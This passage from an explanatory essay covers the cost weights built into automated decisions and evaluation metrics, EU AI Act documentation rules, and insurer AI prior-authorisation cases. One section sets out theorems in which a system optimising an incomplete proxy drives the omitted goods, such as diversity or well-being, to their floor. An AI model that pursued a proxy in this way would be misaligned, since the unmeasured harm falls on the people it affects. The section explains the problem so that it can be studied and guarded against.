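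Regulators can bind every company at once. If one carmaker gives more weight to pedestrians' safety and its cars become slower, it may lose customers to a rival with faster cars. A minimum weight for all carmakers removes that pressure. Governments already make such trade-offs. They let 16-year-olds drive but forbid drunk driving, so Knox and colleagues could use 16-year-old drivers and drunk drivers as rough bounds on the risk society accepts. But regulators move slowly, and a government that set the weights in a news feed would have a dangerous influence over political speech.

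On these arguments, who should set the weights depends on whom the system affects. Users have the best claim when the effects fall mostly on them, as with the order of their own feed. When errors can injure or impoverish other people, there is a good case for a regulator to set a minimum and for those people to help choose the weights above it. In both cases, developers need to check that the weights have the intended effect.

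### The duty to record what a system optimises

The European Union's AI Act leaves the choice of weights largely to developers but will require some of them to document it. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness, its provider must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the relevance of the different parameters. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate.

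The annex also covers decisions about trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A lender's decision to count a default as five times as bad as a lost customer would fit more naturally under what the system optimises for. The annex doesn't require the provider to say who chose that number or whether anyone consulted borrowers.

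These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The documentation is for the authorities, so a refused borrower will have no general right to read it. Social media feeds are not on the Act's high-risk list, but the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to tell users the main parameters of their recommendations and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance.

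## Choosing the metric that judges the model

A team that has agreed on its cost weights can still pick the wrong model, because most of the usual metrics have built-in cost weights. People who report these metrics rarely state those weights, which seldom match the team's.

### Two models that trade places

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a disease. Model A flags 50 people, 30 of whom have it. Model B flags 195 people, 45 of whom have it.

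| | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| False positives | 20 | 150 | 0 |
| False negatives | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 84.5% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 0 |

Model A has higher accuracy and F1, but model B has higher balanced accuracy. On accuracy alone, model B looks worse than having no model.

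Net benefit is the true positives per case minus the false positives per case, with the false positives weighted by the odds at the decision threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, so model B's net benefit is 0.045 − 0.150/19 = 0.037. Its lead of 0.008 over model A is equivalent to finding eight more ill people per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. At 20%, each false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive, and model A has the higher net benefit.

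Model B finds 15 more ill people than model A and raises 130 more false alarms, or 8.7 for each extra person found. Model B therefore ranks higher only if a miss is more than 8.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which means a threshold below 15/145, or about 10%. This calculation assumes that each model flags the same people at every threshold. If the models output probabilities, the team should count the flags again at each threshold.

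### The costs built into each metric

In this table, n is the number of cases, P and N are the numbers of actual positives and negatives, p is the predicted probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and t is the decision threshold.

| Metric | Formula | Assumption about costs | Role of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | A miss and a false alarm are equally bad | Flagging nobody scores well if positives are rare |
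| Balanced accuracy | ½ (TP/P + TN/N) | A miss is as bad as N/P false alarms | Sets the cost ratio |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The ratio changes with the model's own F1 | Rarer positives lower the score |
| AUC | Share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score (ties count half) | An average over cost ratios, weighted by the model's own scores | None, if scores within each class stay the same |
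| Brier score | Average of (p − y)² | Every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally | Rare outcomes make low scores easy to get |
| Log loss | Average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome) | Every threshold counts, the extreme ones most | Rare outcomes make low scores easy to get |
| Net benefit | TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t) | The user sets the ratio by choosing t | Cannot exceed the prevalence |

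Balanced accuracy, like balancing the classes in training, implicitly sets a cost ratio between misses and false alarms, and this ratio rises as the disease becomes rarer. In the example, a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm.

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged cases and positive cases. Flagging one more person with a probability p of being ill adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is above about half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.60 should therefore flag people above a 30% risk, as if a miss were 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. At an F1 of 0.37, the cutoff is 18% and the ratio is 4.4, so F1 gives missed patients less weight relative to false alarms as the model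 improves. F1 also ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class the developer calls positive. If "healthy" were the positive class, model A would score 0.98 and model B 0.91.

The Brier score and log loss evaluate probabilities, but they can also be read as penalties for decisions. Suppose a user flags everyone whose predicted probability is at least t, and the penalty is 2t for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a miss. Averaging the penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score. For example, if an ill person's predicted probability is 0.3, the user misses them at every threshold above 0.3, and the average penalty is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. Half of the thresholds in the Brier score are above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, which is unusual in medicine. Log loss weights the penalty at each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about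 25 times as much as one of 50%, but so does a threshold of 99%.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, set out these results, most of them decades old, alongside a less obvious one for AUC. Let π be the prevalence and R(c) the average cost of decisions at threshold c, when a false alarm costs c and a miss 1 − c. For a calibrated model,

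AUC = 1 − (average of R over the model's own scores) / (2π(1 − π)).

The calibrated model in the earlier example of 1,000 patients gave 800 of them a risk of 1%, 150 a risk of 10% and 50 a risk of 60%. Its AUC is 0.88. The formula puts 80% of the weight on a threshold of 1%, where a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. It puts no weight on 4.8%, the threshold for a hospital that considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms. A model with differently spread scores would have different weights, so comparing the two AUCs would judge each model by a different trade-off between misses and false alarms.

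### An essay scorer that hardly ever gave a six

Metrics for graded outcomes contain costs too. The essay-scoring team that Guerdan and colleagues describe used marks from one to six and adopted the most prominent metric in the field, quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O<sub>ij</sub> / Σ(i − j)² E<sub>ij</sub>.

O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of essays to which a human gave mark i and the model gave mark j, and E<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. A two-mark error counts four times as much as a one-mark error.

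Optimising this metric produced a model that almost never gave the top mark. The squared penalty is a likely reason. Suppose an essay has a 40% chance of deserving a six, a 35% chance of a five and a 25% chance of a four. Giving it a six has an expected squared error of 1.35, while giving it a five has one of 0.65, so the five is the safer mark even though six is the likeliest. (The bottom of the fraction also depends on how widely the model spreads its marks, so the real calculation is less simple.)

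Some students would not accept this and rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score. The team eventually switched to a metric that balanced accuracy against keeping some chance of a six. They had found the fault by looking at the marks the model gave, since the agreement figure alone would not have revealed it.

### Metrics that reward wrong probabilities

A metric is "proper" if, on average, no predictions can score better than the true probabilities. Suppose 100 people each have a 20% risk, and the decision threshold is 10%. A model that predicts the correct risk flags all of them and has an accuracy of 20%, while a model that wrongly predicts 5% flags nobody and has an accuracy of 80%. Net benefit ranks the correct model higher, at 0.11 versus 0.

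In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) checked whether 32 measures are proper and whether each one either leaves out costs or handles them correctly. Seventeen passed both tests, and only F1 failed both. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and balanced accuracy only when the threshold equals the prevalence.

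They illustrated the problem with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 894 women who had surgery. ADNEX underestimated the risk, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. After the researchers recalibrated it, the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy, F1 and most other summary measures of classification got markedly worse. A team that judged by accuracy would therefore have kept the version with the worse probabilities. The recalibrated probabilities were higher and put more women above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, which increased both the cancers found and the false alarms. The researchers fitted the recalibration to the same women they tested it on, which guaranteed some of the improvement but not the fall in accuracy.

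The case also shows why a model's net benefit needs to be compared with that of not using the model. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, but giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half of the tumours were malignant. This difference is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women.

### When the costs are known only roughly

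Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX anywhere from 5% to 40%. A team in this position can calculate net benefit at several thresholds and plot it, which gives a decision curve. For models A and B, some points on the curves are:

| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss | Model A | Model B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0298 | 0.0435 | 0.0404 |
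| 5% | 19 | 0.0289 | 0.0371 | 0.0000 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0278 | 0.0283 | −0.0556 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0250 | 0.0075 | −0.1875 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.0214 | −0.0193 | −0.3571 |

If everyone involved puts the threshold between 1% and 10%, model B has the higher net benefit across that range and they don't need to agree on an exact figure. Above 23%, model B is worse than flagging nobody. If the plausible range is 5% to 20%, the two models' net benefit lines cross inside it, and the team has to average net benefit over the range. With equal weight on each threshold, the average is 0.027 for model A and 0.023 for model B. A team that thinks 5% is much more likely than 20% could reasonably give the lower thresholds more weight and choose model B.

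For models that output probabilities, Flores and colleagues derived a shortcut for averaging over a range from a to b. It moves every prediction outside the range to the nearest end, so with a range of 5% to 20%, a prediction of 60% becomes 20%. Nothing is lost, because the system would flag that person at every threshold in the range anyway. With p′ and y′ for the predictions and outcomes after this step, the bounded Brier score is

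[average of (p′ − y)² − average of (y′ − y)²] / (b − a).

The researchers tried a bounded log loss, built in the same way, on breast cancer risk data. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk, but different authorities have set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The models included two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and a logistic regression that used breast density. The researchers had modified one XGBoost version for a threshold of 2%.

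| Model | AUC (higher is better) | Log loss, all thresholds (lower is better) | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, modified for 2% | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

A different model scores best on each metric. The last column matters for the decision about tamoxifen, and the best model there has by far the worst log loss overall. It would be a poor choice for telling women their risk, because its probabilities are unreliable outside the narrow range.

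### Decision curves, cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists have their own plots for the same purpose. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares them with decision curves. All three have the threshold, or equivalently the cost ratio, on the horizontal axis.

| | Decision curve | Brier curve | Cost curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Net benefit | Expected cost | Expected cost |
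| Cost of a miss | 1 | 2(1 − t) | 2(1 − t) |
| Cost of a false alarm | t/(1 − t) | 2t | 2t |
| Cutoff applied to the scores | t | t | Whichever is cheapest on the test data |
| Effect of poor calibration | Lowers the curve | Raises the curve | None |

The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score. At any threshold t, net benefit equals the prevalence minus C/[2(1 − t)], where C is the Brier curve's cost at t, so the model with the lower cost always has the higher net benefit. For model A at a threshold of 20%, net benefit is 0.05 − 0.040/1.6 = 0.025, as before.

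Averaging the two curves over a range of thresholds can rank the models differently, because the curves assume different costs as the threshold changes. Between thresholds of 0.5% and 20%, model A has the higher average net benefit (0.0276 against 0.0272), but model B has the lower average cost on the Brier scale (0.0397 against 0.0400). These differences are tiny, so a team could accept either model.

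The right costs depend on why the threshold varies. Flores and colleagues favour the Brier scale when patients agree on how bad an untreated cancer is but disagree about the side effects of treatment. A patient who dreads the side effects gains less from correct treatment and loses more from needless treatment. On the Brier scale, the gain falls as the loss rises, whereas net benefit keeps the gain from a true positive fixed.

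Millard and colleagues found that each assumption holds only in special cases. For example, a heart disease model could lead to lifestyle advice alone or to advice plus statins. The threshold for adding statins is higher because they cost more and have side effects, but they also prevent more disease. The Brier scale's fixed total would be right only if adding statins prevented no disease, and net benefit's fixed gain only if the extra benefit exactly offset the extra burden. Where an average is necessary, Millard and colleagues recommend working out the costs from the actual treatments. This is sound advice, but it requires figures that a team with only a rough range was trying to do without.

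A cost curve uses the best cutoff at each cost ratio, so the gap between it and the Brier curve also shows how much recalibration could save. Millard and colleagues show how to make the same comparison on a decision curve. In their simulated data, recalibration alone would substantially raise net benefit at thresholds between 10% and 60%. A team that sees a gap like this should recalibrate before it pays for new data or a new model.

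### When the prevalence changes

Which of models A and B is better can also change while the costs stay the same. Suppose a second clinic has the same threshold of 5%, but only 1% of its patients are ill. If the models keep their sensitivity and specificity, model A will find 6 of the 10 ill people in 1,000 and model B will find 9. Their false alarms will rise slightly, to 21 and 156. Model A's net benefit is then 0.0049 and model B's is 0.0008, so the clinic should choose A. Model B would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

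This kind of change is called label shift. The share of ill people changes, but the model's inputs have the same distribution as before among ill people and among healthy people. A calibrated model's probabilities then also need correcting. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% in the first clinic would have a risk of 4.6% in the second, which is below the threshold.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for a developer who does not know where a model will be used. The developer fixes the cost ratio and gives the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. The metric, a clipped version of log loss, is the average net benefit over that range after the correction for prevalence. The average weights prevalences evenly on a log-odds scale, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is centred near 1 in 1,000. If the costs are also uncertain,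 the formulas become much harder to compute and interpret.

They applied the same kind of averaging, with equal error costs, to a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. The score had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but its average accuracy over a range of death rates was lower for them. It separated African American patients well by risk, but its probabilities for them were badly calibrated, and AUC does not measure calibration. The public data contained too few deaths among African American patients to establish whether the pattern holds more widely.

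### Training a model for net benefit

A model can also be trained to maximise net benefit directly. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) does this for scorecards, which people can add up by hand. Its program searches for whole-number points that maximise the total net benefit over a set of thresholds, minus a penalty for each feature used.

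One scorecard, built from data on 150,000 borrowers, predicts serious late payment. It gives 9 points for any earlier late payment, up to 15 for the share of available credit in use, and 1 for having at least eight loans or credit lines. It takes off 2 points for being 52 or older and 1 for having a property loan. A 40-year-old who has paid late before, uses half of their available credit and has three credit lines scores 9 + 5 = 14, which corresponds to a risk of 14%.

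Chi and Birbil also proved that, for a given set of thresholds, a high total net benefit guarantees a minimum AUC, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee any level of net benefit. On eight public datasets, however, their scorecards had no significant advantage in net benefit over models trained in the usual way. The scorecards were significantly better calibrated than two of the seven alternatives, but the researchers measured calibration with the same risk bands that the scorecards use to assign probabilities, which probably favoured the scorecards. For the borrowers' data, they trained a new scorecard on three-quarters of the cases and tested it on the rest. Its area under the net benefit curve was 0.0115, against 0.0116 for ordinary logistic regression, but it was simpler, with four features instead of eight.

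The main experiments used ten equally weighted thresholds from 0% to 90%. Over such a wide range, an ordinary loss already has much the same effect. The tamoxifen example suggests that the gain is larger when the range is narrow, but these experiments did not test that.

### The case for AUC and the reply

A researcher comparing two ways to train a neural network may have no particular hospital, threshold or prevalence in mind. AUC lets them compare how well the two networks rank cases without making these up. Poor ranking is also harder to fix later than poor calibration, because recalibration can correct the probabilities but leaves their order unchanged. AUC also suits some real uses that depend on the order of the scores, such as giving intensive care beds to the highest-scoring patients when the number of beds varies.

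Van Calster and colleagues reject the common criticism that AUC is misleading for rare diseases and should be replaced by F1 or the area under the precision–recall curve. They argue that a disease's rarity doesn't indicate how harmful it is to miss, and that both replacements leave out the people whom the model correctly classifies as healthy.

AUC is not enough once somebody has to act on the scores. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the model would then advise every woman against advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues accept this, and say that no value of AUC shows a model to be useful. The data scientist who let projects go ahead at an AUC of 0.7 was therefore using a measure of ranking to judge usefulness. Log loss and the Brier score also work without a chosen threshold but, unlike AUC, they penalise bad probabilities,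 so a researcher with no particular use in mind can report one of them next to AUC.

For a medical model with a known use, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over the plausible thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. Common practice differs. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while AUC was the most common metric at the third, which covers health. Fewer than 15% used log loss or the Brier score to judge the finished model. Many of these papers present a method without a specific use, which is a fair reason to report AUC but not accuracy, because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

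## What happens when the metric leaves something out

A harm left out of the calculation has a cost weight of zero, so a system that minimises the remaining costs will allow any amount of that harm to save a dollar. An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing it.

A scheduling program decides how often to inspect an operator's 200 machines. Each inspection costs $500, and each serious failure costs the operator $20,000 in repairs and lost work.

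| Schedule | Cost of inspections | Serious failures a year | Cost of failures to the operator | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $1,200,000 | 2 | $40,000 | $1,240,000 |
| Quarterly | $400,000 | 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly | $100,000 | 12 | $240,000 | $340,000 |

The program picks yearly inspection because it has the lowest operating cost. Suppose each failure also does H dollars of harm to other people. Going from yearly to quarterly inspection costs $160,000 more and prevents seven failures, so it is worthwhile if H is more than 160,000 / 7, or about $22,900. Going from quarterly to monthly costs another $740,000 and prevents three more failures, so it is worthwhile if H is more than about $246,700.

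The program's settings include no weight for harm to other people, so a reviewer who checked them would find no wrong number. Dividing one weight by another, as Knox and colleagues did with the driving rewards, would not reveal the omission either.

The operator's own losses give other people some protection. If skipping all inspections led to 25 failures a year, it would cost the operator $500,000, so the program would not choose it. But if an insurer paid for those failures, the operator would lose nothing and the program would skip the inspections.

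### How far the true goal can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how bad the result can get when a system optimises only some of the things that matter. In their model, L attributes describe the state of the world. True utility, U, depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The model assumes that:

- more of any attribute is better, so U rises with each one, and the proxy rises with each attribute it includes;
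- resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the system had not settled.

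Their example is a website that recommends content. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. From an invented starting point, the system could take this path:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
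|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute, or (∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s). Here it equals 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are the same, and every later trade loses more utility than it gains. The proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the turning point.

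In this example the loss has a limit. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources, because its square would grow, so the system stops at zero. A simpler example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, can show a loss without limit. It has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can be at most 20. Neth sets the floor of y at 0, and lower floors give these results:

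| Floor of y | x after optimisation | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

The best possible utility is 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32. Lowering the floor adds almost nothing to x, but the system reduces y to zero to get that small gain.

The second theorem generalises this. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising any proxy that leaves out an attribute will eventually push true utility below u, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The theorem holds exactly when, for every u, the states that the resources allow and that have utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes utility below u. Diminishing returns ensure this under some technical conditions.

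### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem shows that a proxy would do unlimited harm if the omitted attribute could fall without limit. Its most important limitation is that many attributes have a floor. Neth points out that if x and y both start at 2, with a floor of 0, optimising x raises true utility from 4 to 4.25.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. This makes the condition too strict, since optimising a proxy can do a lot of harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

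The guarantee also fails if trades never turn from good to bad. Suppose x + y can be at most 5 and utility is x + 2y. Moving a unit from x to y always raises utility by 1, so a proxy of y alone leads to the best possible state. But a proxy of x alone would still do harm, so not every proxy is safe when the condition fails.

Both theorems also assume that attributes compete for resources. If lowering an omitted attribute frees no resources that could raise the proxy, optimizing the proxy gives no incentive to lower that attribute. Neither theorem specifies how long the damage takes, so a system that stops early may do only good.

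### When a proxy harms and when it helps

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. "Minimal Balance" requires that, in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. The first theorem shows that optimising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its floor, so it cannot lead to such a state. "Actual Balance" requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

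With a floor of 0, Neth's example always meets the first condition, and optimising x ends 2.4 short of the best possible utility. Whether it meets the second depends on the starting point. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but rises slightly if both start at 2, as above. Measuring and maximising true utility instead of using the proxy is worthwhile only if doing so uses up at most 2.4 units of utility.

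Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it is the assumption that the state the proxy leads to is worse than today's. A developer can still use it to ask whether the metric omits anything whose complete loss no gain in the metric could make up for. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers might make up for the papers being slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant.

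A proxy can also help when it omits the true goal. Suppose the scheduling program minimised only the cost of failures to the operator and ignored the cost of inspections. It would still leave out harm to other people, but it would choose monthly inspection, which has the fewest failures. The proxy works because failures cause both the operator's losses and the harm, so every schedule that reduces one also reduces the other.

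It would stop working if the program could also choose cheaper repairs that lead to more failures. Neth notes that the first theorem also covers such correlated proxies, and that a correlation may vanish once a system starts optimising. Past data are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe, because they may not include the options the system will find. The developer needs to know whether each available way of improving the proxy also improves the true goal.

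### Savings targets at CVS

American health insurers provide an example. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance, usually require the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before a patient can move from hospital to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examines how the three largest insurers handled these requests, using more than 280,000 pages of their documents.

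In 2019, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, was developing a model to predict whether its staff would approve an admission. Automatically approving the requests most likely to be approved would save the cost of reviewing them. The company tested the model on past requests at two settings. Under "Maximize savings", a request was approved only if the saving on its review exceeded the expected cost of care that staff would have denied. Under "Maximize auto-approvals", more requests were approved, up to the point where the total savings on reviews equaled the total expected cost of such care.

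| Nearly 500,000 Medicare Advantage requests | Maximize savings | Maximize auto-approvals |
|---|---|---|
| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | About $3.6 million saved | More than $400,000 lost |

A "mistake" was an automatic approval of a request that CVS staff thought they should deny. The published figures don't account for the harm to patients who needed care and waited for it or did not get it.

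CVS's later estimates suggest how much leaving out harm to patients could matter. In October 2022, it estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million, or about $76 each. At these averages, automatic approval saves money only if the chance that a reviewer would deny the request is below 76 / 11,100, or about 0.7%. If sending a request to a reviewer does an average of $500 of harm to each patient who needs the admission, through delay or wrongful denial, the threshold rises to (76 + 500) / (11,100 + 500), or about 5%.

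The model's mistake rate was 5.2% for admissions to nursing and rehabilitation facilities and 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall, but only 2% of those to nursing and rehabilitation facilities.

CVS replied that it did not use these models to decide admissions in the years the investigation covered. It began using the model in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities, and said that none of its automated tools could issue a final denial. The tests therefore show what the company counted as a good result, but not that any patient lost care because of the models.

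A savings target had a more direct effect on another CVS system. In April 2021, managers asked a vice president to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for 2022. One proposal was to deploy Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities and reduce spending on their stays. The company introduced it in Ohio and Kentucky and had approved it for 16 states by late 2022. CVS first expected to save $10 to $15 million over three years, then raised the forecast to $77.3 million. If the programme succeeded, CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge it partly by how much it reduced stays. The company ended the programme in 2023.

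The Senate's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and chose which documents to quote. They had no data on how patients' health changed. CVS's denial rate for this kind of care also stayed fairly stable, although the number of requests that needed approval rose by 57.5% while enrolment rose by about 40%.

### What appeals reveal about wrongful denials

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing and rehabilitation care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. A federal inspector general found that the company later reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients or their doctors appealed, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

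This is strong evidence that many denials were wrong, but it doesn't give the error rate for all denials. The same problem affects a figure from a lawsuit over nH Predict, a UnitedHealth subsidiary's algorithm for forecasting how many days of care a patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely quoted "90% error rate" to the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

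The insurers told the subcommittee that people make all final denials. The protection this gives depends on how the company judges those people. According to Potter, the subsidiary's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Reviewers under that rule have a strong reason to agree with the algorithm even when they think it is wrong.

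### Paying reviewers a share of the savings

Public Medicare is now testing a savings incentive of its own in a pilot named WISeR. Since 1 January 2026, technology companies have reviewed requests for certain treatments in six states. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* states that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays these companies a share of the spending their denials prevent, adjusted for accuracy and speed.

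CMS defends the design by citing its safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, CMS audits the decisions, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company gets one payment per patient for each service and pays for handling resubmissions itself. It also loses the payment if an appeal overturns the denial.

Withholding payment deters wrongful denials only to the extent that people challenge them. Patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of denials in 2023. If people challenged 12% of WISeR's wrongful denials and won every time, the companies would still keep the payments for the other 88%, except for any that an audit caught. People may challenge more than 12% because resubmission is free, but a denial still counts as a saving if the patient gives up.

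*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study of the programme's first six months. Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, while use of untargeted services did not change significantly. The targeted treatments often do little good, so some of the reduction is probably an improvement. But the study only counted treatments, so it cannot show whether people who went without them were worse off.

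The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for documents about the pilot. Writing on its behalf in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the documents contain reports of widespread delays and of harm to patients. Such reports show that harm may be occurring but not how often. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) describes how CMS also wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March with concerns about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

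### Prices, limits and trade-off curves

The operator of the 200 machines could fix the schedule by adding a price, H, for the harm to other people. The price need not be exact, since any H between $22,900 and $246,700 leads to quarterly inspection. But a system that uses prices will allow more harm whenever prevention becomes more expensive. Suppose H is $100,000 and the cost of an inspection rises from $500 to $5,000. The total cost, including harm, is then $4.6 million for quarterly inspection and $2.44 million for yearly inspection, so the program goes back to yearly inspection and 12 failures.

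A hard limit of five expected failures a year would keep the quarterly schedule at either inspection cost, but the program would gain nothing by doing better than the limit. Suppose new sensors cost $70,000 a year and prevent three of the five failures, which saves the operator $60,000. The program would not buy them, even though they would protect other people for a net cost of only $3,333 per failure prevented.

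A limit can also be ambiguous. If failures occur independently, a schedule that averages five a year will have more than five in about 38% of years. A rule that allows more than five failures in at most one year in 20 would require monthly inspection, which would cost an extra $740,000 a year.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse an extreme limit, under which the system must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy weighs the remaining attributes as true utility does. But someone has to identify the omitted attributes and detect changes in them. Neth objects that people use proxies because they often can't do this.

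The operator could instead keep the goals separate and show the responsible people a trade-off curve of failures against operating cost, so that they can choose a schedule without first agreeing on H. A curve can also show options that would never be chosen using H. Suppose inspecting eight times a year leads to four failures and an operating cost of $880,000. This beats quarterly inspection only if H is above $380,000 and beats monthly inspection only if H is below $180,000, so no value of H makes it the best choice. People who refuse to accept more than four failures but can't afford monthly inspection might still prefer this schedule.

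Showing the options fails if the people who choose don't suffer the harm, or if the comparison leaves the harm out. CVS compared two settings side by side, but by what each would cost the company. A curve also becomes hard to read when there are many goals. With five goals, showing every pair would take ten charts.

A price suits a harm that the responsible people are willing to trade against money. Otherwise a limit is better. If they haven't decided, they should look at the curve first. All three remedies work only for harms that somebody has thought of.

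### Harms that nobody has listed

Limiting optimisation gives some protection against harms nobody has thought of. In the website example, most of the loss in true utility comes from the last steps of optimisation. Stopping when the proxy reaches 12, which is 85% of its maximum, leaves true utility at 19.5, close to the best possible 20. Continuing to the proxy's maximum reduces true utility to 14.1.

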